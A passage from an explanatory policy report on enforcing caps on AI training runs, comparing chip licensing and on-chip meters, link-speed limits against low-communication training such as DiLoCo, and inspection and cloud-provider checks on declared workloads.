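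This is much closer to a run cap than Petrie's meter is, since the total stays with the model through a pause, a move to another building or a change of chips. Its main gap is that models trained on ordinary chips have no receipts, including the powerful open-weight models that anyone can already download. The authority would have to assign those models a figure or keep them off flexHEG chips. It would also have to decide whether a model's total should include the compute of any other model that wrote its training data. The European Commission has so far decided against this for parent models.

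The checks could also slow training, because chips in a large cluster exchange results constantly and every exchange would pass through a secure processor at each end. Ansari points out that the published work doesn't estimate the slowdown. Petrie and colleagues call the software a significant but solvable challenge. If it proved too slow to check every operation in real time, they would have auditors examine the receipts afterwards, which would reveal an oversized run but not prevent it.

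### Three ways to build the meter

Ansari compares flexHEG with two alternatives. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes one of them, which would scatter thousands of tiny "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, that runs only while the block has a valid licence. When the chip switches on, every block starts with an allowance of zero. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

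A block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie would vary the design of the blocks so that a flaw in one kind of cryptography wouldn't unlock the whole chip. Ansari thinks the transistor budget is tight because circuits that resist eavesdropping and electrical interference take up more space, as the makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned.

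The cheapest option would adapt counters that chips already have. According to the think tank RAND, whose work Ansari summarises, the H100 counts FLOP, instructions, memory access, power and traffic to other chips. A licence could set a maximum for these counters. However, designers included them to find faults, and owners can access them through the firmware, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat.

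| | Security blocks | Secure processor (flexHEG) | Existing counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a chip stops | Thousands of blocks withhold essential functions | A separate processor blocks instructions | Firmware enforces a maximum reading |
| Extra hardware | About 0.5% of the chip for 10,000 blocks | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | Little or none |
| Can it add up a run? | No, it measures one chip's use | Yes, with receipts | Only if someone collects and links the readings |
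| Main weakness | Each block is small and physically exposed | One enclosure protects everything | Owners can reach the counters through firmware |

Ansari would use existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and sealed processors for international agreements. In a system that limits both hardware holdings and training runs, the blocks look best suited to enforcing the hardware limit, since they are meant to make unlicensed chips useless. Only the secure processor was designed to handle both limits.

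RAND's version of offline licensing would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. This is gentler on an owner whose licence lapses by mistake, but a large stock of slowed chips would still provide a lot of compute. Fifty thousand unlicensed H100s would be as fast as 500 licensed ones. If they could still work together efficiently, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven weeks. Under MIRI's limits, then, an expired licence would have to stop the chip altogether.

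### Readiness

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could produce trial firmware in three months and a sturdier version in six, then send it to new and existing chips within a year. Nearly two years later, Ansari's April 2026 survey still classes on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototypes. It rates any scheme as speculative if several parties must sign before a training run can start.

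The most widely used dates come from *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2024. Ansari cites its estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If serious work began now, the hardware would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

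The second stage might go faster if chip sales keep growing as they have. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, chips sold in the two years after a change would far outweigh all earlier ones. But the earlier ones would still amount to more than today's entire stock, and none of them would need a licence. O'Gara and colleagues therefore see particular value in methods that work on existing chips. This favours firmware, even though it is less secure.

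Some of the parts already exist. Intel has sold Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain features of a processor they already own. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and a start-up called Mithril Security demonstrated that the security module of an Intel processor could be used to restrict the use of an AI model (CNAS, 2024). Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a flexHEG prototype that would cost under $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI chip, but they did not intend the prototype to meet their full security requirements.

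Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is the nearest thing in wide use to a system that stops chips without a licence, and it will soon be compulsory for many cloud companies outside the United States. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors. Like those in the Chip Security Act, these checks are about where chips are, and they wouldn't switch off a chip found in the wrong place. They could still make a licensing scheme easier to run, since a regulator could refuse to renew a licence until the owner had shown where the chip was.

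### Who would attack the chips?

A licensing scheme has to secure a chip against its own owner, whereas computer security usually protects a machine's owner from outsiders. The owner can keep the chip in a private laboratory for as long as an attack takes, so whether the scheme works depends heavily on the owner's resources and on how much they fear being caught.

An ordinary company trying to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly look for flaws in the software. Ansari thinks that signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot can deal with this, and high-end chips already have both in some form. A well-funded criminal group could also use commercially available tools to attack the hardware, either by measuring its power use to extract secrets or by disturbing its electricity supply to make a check fail. RAND warns that the H100's current protections don't defend the chip's operation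 against someone with physical access.

Researchers have repeatedly defeated protected areas inside processors. Ansari mentions three attacks on Intel's SGX technology (Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe). In October 2025, academic teams published more attacks, including WireTap and TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment and physical access to break protections on recent server processors. Manufacturers generally don't promise that these products will stop sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable when a cloud company is guarding its own building, but anyone designing a licensing scheme has to assume that the person in the building is the attacker.

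A specialist interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that whenever security researchers had obtained a hardware security module, the part of a chip reserved for security, they had been able to break its guarantees. Other interviewees often still recommended such modules. The two views are compatible because a module can make an attack slower and more expensive without making it impossible.

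Governments have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits directly. Ansari doubts that even they could do this to thousands of chips at a reasonable cost, and Petrie similarly aimed to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. Whether that is good enough depends on the run cap. As with hidden clusters, 10,000 unlocked H100s would take years to reach the ban in *A Narrow Path*, but 100 could reach MIRI's in less than a year. Even at $100,000 per chip, roughly three times the price of the chip itself, unlocking 100 would cost $10 million, and the main attacker Petrie imagines has $1 billion.

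FlexHEG's sealed enclosure is meant to make each chip hard to open. A fine web of conductors around it would detect a cut or a drill hole, wipe any secrets and permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Companies have used enclosures like this for more than 20 years to protect the small processors that handle cryptographic keys. AI chips are harder to seal because they run so hot. Petrie and colleagues calculate that even with solid copper two centimetres thick, an H100 using 700 watts would be 42°C hotter than the outside of its box. They expect engineers to solve the heat problem, but don't know whether a government could defeat the best enclosures.

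False alarms would be expensive too. If each enclosure destroyed its chip by mistake once in a hundred years, a company with 50,000 chips would lose about 500 a year, worth some $15 million. A seal that nobody may open also makes it harder to replace broken parts, which operators have to do regularly.

Chips may not need perfect seals if inspectors can visit them. Ansari argues for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find later, as with the seals used in nuclear inspections. This works against a government that is cheating secretly and would face serious consequences if caught, but not against one that has decided to leave the agreement openly. It also can't help with chips that have disappeared into a hidden site, where a licence would be most useful, so those chips need locks that withstand tampering.

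The most efficient attack might be to insert a hidden flaw at the design stage or in the factory, which could weaken every chip in a production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects well enough against this and recommends several layers of defence. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

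### Who holds the off-switch?

A country that imports chips that need a licence to run gives someone abroad the power to shut down its data centres. Ansari considers this a political objection that better engineering can't remove, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a country's reactors. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any, and argued in August that building kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments.

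Chipmakers also have commercial reasons to resist. Stronger security can delay a new chip or reduce its performance, and customers may prefer chips that no foreign regulator can stop. Petrie thinks licensing could win over manufacturers if it let them sell to countries that export controls now exclude. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They think licensing is more likely to keep those controls from spreading to other countries, because governments would need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before relaxing existing ones.

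Much depends on how far buyers trust the design. FlexHEG's design would be open for anyone to examine, and the owner could review any information before it left the building. For two rival blocs that don't trust each other, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that each bloc build its own secure processor. Every chip would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs disagreed. Aarne and Petrie imagine this raising the cost of security from perhaps 5% to 10% of the total. They advise against letting one bloc build the only secure processor for the other's chips, because the builder might hide a flaw that let it restrict those chips.

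The usual reply to fears of remote shutdown is that several governments should hold the keys jointly. Petrie suggests that a licence might need signatures from two-thirds of an approved group of regulators, and Petrie and colleagues would require a similar quorum for changes to flexHEG's rules. No single government could then secretly license its own chips, and a thief would have to steal several keys. All the chips would still depend on the same set of keys, however.

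Licences expire, so key holders can stop a chip by refusing to sign a new one. If nine governments held keys and six had to sign, any four could shut down every chip in the scheme by withholding their signatures. With only two key holders, such as the United States and China under the MIRI draft, each could halt the other's data centres if both had to sign. If one signature were enough, each could license its own chips and the scheme would restrain neither.

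FlexHEG could make a deadlock less disruptive. Its chips would need new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months, but owners could always return to a basic set of rules that the parties had approved permanently. Petrie and colleagues suggest that these rules might contain only a maximum cluster size. A hostile veto would then break up large clusters but leave the chips running. However, any owner could also escape the cap on training runs by returning to the basic rules, which would leave only the limit on cluster size.

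## Can slower links between chips cap the size of a run?

FlexHEG's basic rules might limit only how many chips can work together. Such a limit depends on the links between chips, because ordinary training requires chips to exchange data quickly. Slow enough links would make it impractical to train a frontier model in the usual way, even with thousands of chips. But developers have learned to train with far less communication, and most of the proposed link limits would only make training with these newer methods more expensive.

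### Why training needs faster links than inference

Developers usually train a large model by giving a full copy of it to each of many groups of chips and feeding each copy different data. After each batch, every group calculates a gradient, a list of proposed changes with one entry for every parameter. The groups average their gradients, update their copies and start the next batch. Since a gradient is about as big as the model, each group has to send and receive about a whole model's worth of data every few seconds. During inference, a group that has already loaded the model only has to receive questions and send answers.

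Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated the data rates needed to train Llama 3.1 405B and to answer questions with it. Meta trained this 405-billion-parameter model mostly in groups of 128 H100s. Its gradient takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and each batch took 6.2 seconds, so each group would have to send 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and receive as much. To answer questions, the same group would need to take in about 85 kilobytes of text per second, 1.5 million times less.

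The difference is smaller for models that handle images or video. Inference also needs fast links within each group, because large models don't fit on one chip. At 16-bit precision, Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s, and Scher and Thiergart think groups of around 128 chips might serve such models most efficiently. A limit on link speed that spares inference therefore has to allow fast links within fairly large groups.

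At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, a group of 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in three months without exchanging data with any other group. It would take 250 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the level at which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban runs. Limits on link speed are therefore a poor way to enforce a low cap on run size, but could in principle help to enforce a high one.

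### Fixed sets and restricted cables

In a fixed set, chips can exchange data at full speed only within a group authorised in advance, and their links to all other chips are much slower. The US government took an interest in this idea in 2023, when BIS asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of exported chips to train powerful models. The limit under discussion for links outside an authorised group was about 1 GB/s.

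The effect would depend heavily on whether a rule applied that limit to each chip or to the whole group. If a group of 128 chips had to share 1 GB/s, exchanging one of Llama's gradients would take more than 13 minutes, and conventional training would be about 130 times slower. If each chip had its own 1 GB/s, the group would have 128 GB/s in total, which is almost as much as conventional training needs, according to Scher and Thiergart's calculations.

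A manufacturer would build a fixed set into the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting a data centre's cables instead, using network equipment with a physical switch. One setting would let a group of chips communicate with the outside at full speed, and the other would limit them to about 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) in each direction. A byte is eight bits, so this is 8,000 times slower than 1 GB/s. Loading Llama at that speed would take 75 days, so operators could use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

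Inspectors could check the switches in person and with cameras, without seeing the developer's code, data or model. They would also have to rule out hidden connections, for which Scher and Thiergart suggest metal enclosures that block radio signals. This method works on chips already in use, but only in buildings that inspectors can enter. A government that left the agreement could quickly replace the equipment.

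A built-in limit would stay with the chip even if it were smuggled to a hidden site, as long as the owner couldn't break the protection. However, Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that manufacturers can't add fixed sets to existing chips unless they already have suitable firmware. Older chips without it would remain unrestricted until they wore out.

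The MIRI draft uses link speed only to define a cluster, so a cluster in a declared facility can have links of any speed. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), faster than internet connections outside data centres, so that ordinary people wouldn't break the rules by accident. Developers can now train models over much slower connections. The definition also includes chips that work together over any network, which would cover such training, but an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing to apply that part.

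### Nvidia's slower chips and DeepSeek-V3

Export controls have already tested a mild link limit. Under the US rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it calculated very fast and its links had a total speed of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia made versions for China that kept the calculating speed that matters for AI but had slower links. The A800 and H800 both had 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100 and 900 GB/s for the H100. A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied on calculating speed, which put both chips under control.

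The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into reducing communication between chips and overlapping it with calculation. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The rest belong to specialised parts of the model, called experts, which are spread across different chips. Each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, so DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers. The engineers also avoided a common way of dividing each layer of the model among chips because it requires especially heavy communication. They wrote their own communication software and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit.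 On each chip, 20 of the 132 processing units handled communication instead of calculation.

This suggests that communication took up some of the chips' capacity, but it doesn't show how much of that was due to the slower links. DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run on H100s, which would also have used some of their capacity for communication. The figures above imply that V3's training achieved about 35% of the chips' top 16-bit speed, but that is hard to compare with other runs because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits.

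The restriction was also mild. At 400 GB/s, the H800's links were still 400 times faster than the limit under discussion for fixed sets, and the cut didn't affect the separate network between servers. The case shows that a skilled team can train a near-frontier model despite a modest cut in link speed, but not whether it could do so under a limit hundreds of times stricter.

### Training with little communication

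Low-communication training reduces the need for fast links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then compresses the overall change since the last exchange and sends only that to the other sites. A site that exchanges data every 100 steps sends about a hundredth as much as one that does so after every step. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023.

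DeepMind's first tests were small, using 500 local steps on models of up to a few hundred million parameters. Scher and Thiergart describe a later test at 1.1 billion parameters. With 125 local steps, the model did slightly worse than a conventionally trained one, and with 500 it did worse still. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on computers on three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In early 2025, DeepMind reported that it had reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100. Its improved method sends the model in small pieces while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic at each exchange.

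Google's version from April 2026 also lets sites continue without waiting for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates a model with 5 billion parameters in eight data centres. To keep the chips calculating 95% of the time, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s, while the new method needed 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s if it sent each number with 4 bits instead of 16. In a separate test, compressing to 4 bits barely affected prediction errors, but 2 bits raised them by 32%.

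Google also tried the method outside a simulation. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2–5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional training. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because Google hadn't reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run. But the connection speed matters more here, because a fixed set with 1 GB/s (8 Gbit/s) of outside bandwidth would have allowed this run even if each site had to share it.

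A rough calculation suggests the same could be true of much larger models. With 100 local steps, a group training Llama 3.1 405B would calculate for about ten minutes between exchanges. Sending the changes at 4-bit precision over a shared 1 GB/s link would take less than three and a half minutes, so the chips wouldn't have to wait. This doesn't show that the resulting model would be as good as a conventionally trained one. In Google's comparisons, the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters.

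Google developed this method to keep large runs going when chips fail and to use spare or older chips in different places, not to evade regulation. In simulations with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, the new method kept 88% of the system doing useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could adapt to failures. Companies will therefore have commercial reasons to keep improving low-communication training, whether or not anyone limits links.

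### How far it has scaled

According to Rahman, the largest published run using a DiLoCo-type method as of May 2026 was Covenant-72B. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it over the internet with about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times the compute used for INTELLECT-1 and nearly half of what the MIRI draft allows, but only about a thousandth of what the largest conventional runs use, by one estimate.

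Covenant-72B's chips spent 94.5% of their time calculating. Its developers compressed the changes by a factor of 146 with little loss of quality, partly by saving what one message left out and adding it to a later one. Rahman notes that the model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, with substantially less training data. This is encouraging for the method, but better data and techniques since then may explain some of the result.

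Another approach splits a model's layers among several sites. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way over the internet on 500 billion tokens, or about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The median times were 276 milliseconds for each piece of work and 139 milliseconds for communication, so the chips could communicate while they computed. The developers compared the run with a centralised one that used the same compression, so the comparison can show whether spreading out the work harmed the model but not whether compression did.

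Dividing a model among sites also becomes more practical as models grow, according to earlier research cited in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026). If the layers become twice as wide, the sites exchange about twice as much data for each token, but the chips do about four times as much arithmetic, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

Exchanging changes less often keeps chips busier, but copies that train apart for too long learn different things and are harder to combine. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with eight copies and connections of 100 Mbit/s. When the copies exchanged changes every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36% of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.65 to 28.17. Slow links therefore lead to either idle chips or a worse model, although the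 same paper reports other ways of averaging that ease the problem.

Rahman's simulations suggest that these losses increase quickly with the size of the run. The simulations assume ordinary internet connections of 100 Mbit/s and sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents, though some of those sites have more memory than the MIRI draft allows in an unmonitored cluster. A run near 10^24 FLOP would waste about a fifth of its compute, and a run near 10^25 would waste more than three-fifths. At 10^26, small sites would also have to train a model too small for that much compute. Even if 10^26 FLOP remained after the other losses, the resulting model would be only as good as one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25.

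Rahman concludes that low-communication training could still exceed every compute threshold that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed. This conclusion looks well supported for the MIRI draft's limit, since real runs have come within about a factor of two of it. It is much less certain at 10^26 FLOP. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Actual efficiency could be higher than estimated if methods improve, or lower if unexpected problems arise at large scale.

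### Could other limits fill the gap?

A memory limit makes it harder to train a large model at small sites, because each site must hold the whole model or split it with other sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explains that a smaller model needs more training compute to perform as well as a larger one. Before MIRI added a memory test to its definition of a cluster, an owner could stay under the limit on calculating speed by using slower chips with a lot of memory. Rahman, who works at MIRI, recommended the test and estimates that it reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered cluster from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

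That would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP run by only about 50%. But the developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and every extra site requires more purchases and more staff who might report it. *Agora* shows that developers can also divide a model among sites, although Rahman expects the losses from compressing the data sent between sites to add up as developers add more of them.

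Spreading out a run wastes compute, so the developer needs more chips. Cluster registration makes those extra chips harder to obtain if the registry covers most chips. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against governments. The main gap is again older chips, because low-communication training can combine different generations of hardware. A developer could therefore add unregistered old chips to registered new ones.

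A meter that counts a chip's total use would work at any link speed. But as with Petrie's licences, metering each chip wouldn't show which chips trained the same model. FlexHEG's receipts would show this if its secure processors worked as intended and every chip had one. According to Ansari, software that recognises training from a data centre's power use and network traffic also becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the work among several cloud companies. Until secure meters exist, registration and memory limits can make low-communication training more expensive and easier to notice, but they can't measure its total compute.

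### How slow would the links have to be?

The table lists the main link speeds in the same unit. The two chip speeds cover traffic in both directions, but the Llama figures cover only one.

| Speed (Gbit/s) | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 7,200 | Links built into an H100 |
| 3,200 | Links built into an H800 |
| 1,050 | Conventional training of Llama 3.1 405B, for each group of 128 chips |
| 25 | MIRI's test for whether machines form one cluster |
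| 8 | Fixed-set limit of 1 GB/s |
| 2–5 | Google's 12-billion-parameter run across the United States |
| 0.1 | Internet connection in Rahman's main simulations |
| 0.001 | Limit on cables suggested by Scher and Thiergart |
| 0.0007 | Text entering a group of 128 chips that is serving Llama |

Rahman writes that a fixed set would block the communication that DiLoCo needs. A limit of 1 GB/s would not, since it is 80 times faster than the connections in Rahman's main simulations. Those simulations suggest that, for a run of 10^25 FLOP, reducing the speed from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s makes the hardware about 2.4 times as expensive, and reducing it again to 10 Mbit/s multiplies the cost by about 90. A link limit would therefore have to be close to 10 Mbit/s per site to seriously hinder a well-funded developer.

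Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s is stricter still. They chose it to make training about 100 times slower even if developers could reduce communication by a factor of 10,000, with a factor of 100 from exchanging data less often and another 100 from compression. Covenant-72B's training has already used somewhat more compression than they assumed, so the safety margin is shrinking. The limit can't go much lower without interfering with inference, although compressing the text would allow a slightly lower one.

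Such a strict limit is realistic only where inspectors control the cables or manufacturers have built it into the chips. Rahman rejects a cap on ordinary internet speeds, because it would burden everyone else and a developer with expensive chips could easily pay for a better connection. Link limits would do almost nothing about existing chips at undeclared sites. A limit of 1 Mbit/s on a declared data centre that only serves finished models could make secretly joining a large run very slow. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat link speed as a secondary check and would use FLOP or FLOP/s as the main trigger for a pause.

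## How would approval of runs in licensed data centres work?

Slow links can hinder a forbidden run but don't reveal what a permitted data centre is training, so a run cap also needs somebody who can refuse a run before it starts and check that the developer trains only what it described. The MIRI draft gives this job to American and Chinese inspectors inside the data centre. A lighter scheme gives most of it to the cloud companies that rent out chips. These companies could start with records they already keep, but their checks work much better for very large runs by honest customers than for small or disguised runs.

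### One run under the MIRI draft

Suppose our company with 50,000 H100s wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the ban's threshold. It plans to use one of its ten buildings, where the run would take a little over two days on 5,000 chips at 50% utilisation.

Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the company's government must report the run to the agreement's technical body before training begins. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff from the technical body examine the data under supervision, either in the building or through a secure system, and a log records their access. They can ask for more documents and can refuse the run if the company doesn't show them enough.

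Developers often adjust a run partway through, so the staff also agree in advance on small changes that the company may make. The company reports each change when it makes it. Inspectors from both countries check the code in the building to confirm that it uses only approved training methods, but they may not take data or storage devices away. Each side can refuse the run or demand changes, and training can't start until both have approved it in writing.

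During the run, the company has to provide checkpoints on request, including the finished model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some stage of training. The technical body can test these copies, and if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it considers them safe to continue.

The power to pause a run is only useful if test results arrive before the run ends. If the company used all 50,000 chips, its run would finish in less than six hours, and a careful test could easily take longer. Inspectors might therefore need to make the company stop the run at agreed points until the results are ready. The draft leaves such details to an annex that has not yet been written.

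### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Banks check their customers' identities, keep records and block suspicious payments on behalf of governments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for companies that provide computing power.

The first step is to find out who the customer is. Cloud companies already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, but customers can fake much of this. One proposal is to check anyone who wants enough chips to train a frontier model as strictly as banks check risky clients. This can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the business. Such checks are expensive, but few customers need that many chips.

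The provider then records how many chips each customer uses and for how long. It needs these figures for billing, and customers can hardly falsify them. Like the meter in a chip-licensing scheme, this record gives an upper bound on how much training the customer could have done but doesn't show what the customer did with the chips.

Providers could also warn customers, or the regulator, as usage approaches a limit. Ansari describes a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to set warnings at fixed fractions of the limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 560,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, so a provider might ask for an explanation at half that, 280,000 H100-hours.

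A cloud provider can withhold chips until the customer proves it has permission for the run, or close the account. Providers already close accounts for other reasons. They can't easily block one model within an account, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to identify it.

| | MIRI draft | Cloud companies as gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the run | American and Chinese inspectors, with the technical body | The company renting out the chips |
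| What they see | Code, training data and checkpoints | Identity, chip-hours, and some power and network readings |
| When they step in | Before any run above 10^22 FLOP | When a customer orders or uses enough chips for a large run |
| Who can stop it | Either country's inspectors before the start; the technical body during the run | The provider, often on a regulator's orders |
| Data centres owned by the developer | Covered | Missed, unless the law treats the owner as a provider |

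### What exists in 2026

Most of the cloud scheme is ready to use but has little legal backing. In April 2026, Ansari classed billing records, physical inspections and cutting off customers as immediately usable. Ansari rated identity checks a step lower. One provider can carry them out easily, but a customer it rejects can go to another provider or country.

Biden's executive order came closest to making such checks compulsory. Early in 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues noted that, even then, no US rule explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. The order has since been revoked. The EU requires only notification, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The US, the EU and Britain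 do not require developers to get permission before a large training run.

Permanent inspection of private businesses is common in other industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. These inspectors work for the business's own government, so a closer comparison is the 1987 INF treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor the gates of each other's former missile factories. This monitoring allowed them to weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them, but not to go inside the factories. A rival would have to accept a good deal more under MIRI's proposal, because inspectors would enter the building and read the code.

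### Checking declared work

Approving one run is of little use if the company can secretly train another model on other chips in the same data centre, so inspectors have to check what every chip there is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for this called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of each chip's work, and inspectors check its accuracy. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

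Cameras and visits can confirm that nobody has added, removed or rewired chips. Power and heat readings show when chips are busy, which makes it hard to list a working chip as idle. Network readings show which machines are exchanging data. A frontier training run usually keeps thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, and the chips exchange data regularly with each other but little with the outside.

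These power readings still don't show what the chips are calculating. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to a steady 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation could draw the same steady power. Ansari found no published study of how often false alarms would occur if power readings were used to detect training.

A more direct check is to repeat some of the declared work. During a training run, the developer regularly saves the model and records which data it uses next. An inspector picks a stretch of the run at random, loads the model saved at its start, applies the declared code to the declared data, and compares the result with the model saved at the end. Small differences are normal because chips don't always round numbers in the same order, so the inspector needs a rule for how close the match must be.

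Inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work to find a large violation. Suppose our company declares in the register that it spent a month answering customers' questions, but for 11 hours it used all its chips for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP. About 1.6% of the declared chip-hours would be false. If rerunning a false entry always exposed it, inspectors who repeated 190 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a 95% chance of catching the company. A secret run of 10^22 FLOP would take less than seven minutes, and inspectors would have to repeat about 19,000 chip-hours for the same chance. They would also have to time the work, because an owner could finish the declared job early and use the spare hours for training.

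Rerunning is much less ready than inspection. It requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Ansari adds that researchers haven't yet proved that existing protocols are secure against cheating, or built a version that works at the scale of frontier training without slowing it too much.

Under the MIRI draft, if the technical body can't get enough assurance about a set of chips, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must keep confirming that they are off.

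### Recognising training without seeing the code

Software that recognised training from outside readings would spare developers much of this intrusion. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers, which sort workloads into types, reached 95% accuracy on MIT Supercloud data containing readings from individual machines for more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. The classifiers had to distinguish AI workloads across ten model designs. Other researchers have achieved similar accuracy on other kinds of high-performance computing, in some cases using only power readings.

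The 95% figure is weaker evidence about enforcement than it seems. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves so they would know the correct labels, which probably made the software and data more uniform than a real cloud company's. They also used few types and sizes of hardware. Distinguishing one model design from another is also a different task from noticing that a supposed chatbot service is really a training run.

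At this error rate, a classifier would also flag many honest customers' jobs. If a provider handled 10,000 large jobs, ten of which were unapproved training runs, a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would flag about 500 innocent jobs. It would probably also catch nine or ten of the unapproved runs, but the provider would need some other way to tell them from the false alarms. Heim and colleagues suggest combining classifiers with customers' own declarations and investigating the unclear cases.

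Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise. A customer could disguise a run by adding irrelevant network traffic, using unusual number formats or choosing a less efficient training method. Disguise usually wastes compute. That waste might deter a company if the run cost tens of millions of dollars, but it would matter less to a government that badly wanted the model. Scher and Thiergart expect a state's runs to be difficult to classify from power readings alone. They think temporary access to the code could help, because inspectors could then collect correctly labelled examples from the same data centre.

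### Splitting a run among providers

RAND gives the example of a developer dividing a run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP into 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP, each of which continues training the same model from where the previous one stopped. Under the MIRI draft, the full run would need approval, but none of the smaller runs exceeds the approval threshold. A thousand rented H100s at 50% utilisation would finish each smaller run in under six hours and all 58 in two weeks. The developer could also spread the runs across different cloud companies, none of which would see anything unusual.

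Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would deter developers from splitting a run across providers. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, a significantly better model needs about ten times as much compute, so the developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. That argument is good for the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, but MIRI's approval threshold is 10,000 times lower, so even a small cloud company could supply enough chips for one piece of the run.

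Providers could instead pool their records, as Seferis and Fist (2026) describe in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Each provider measures a job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. A central body then groups these jobs by customer. It adds up jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, inspectors investigate the customer.

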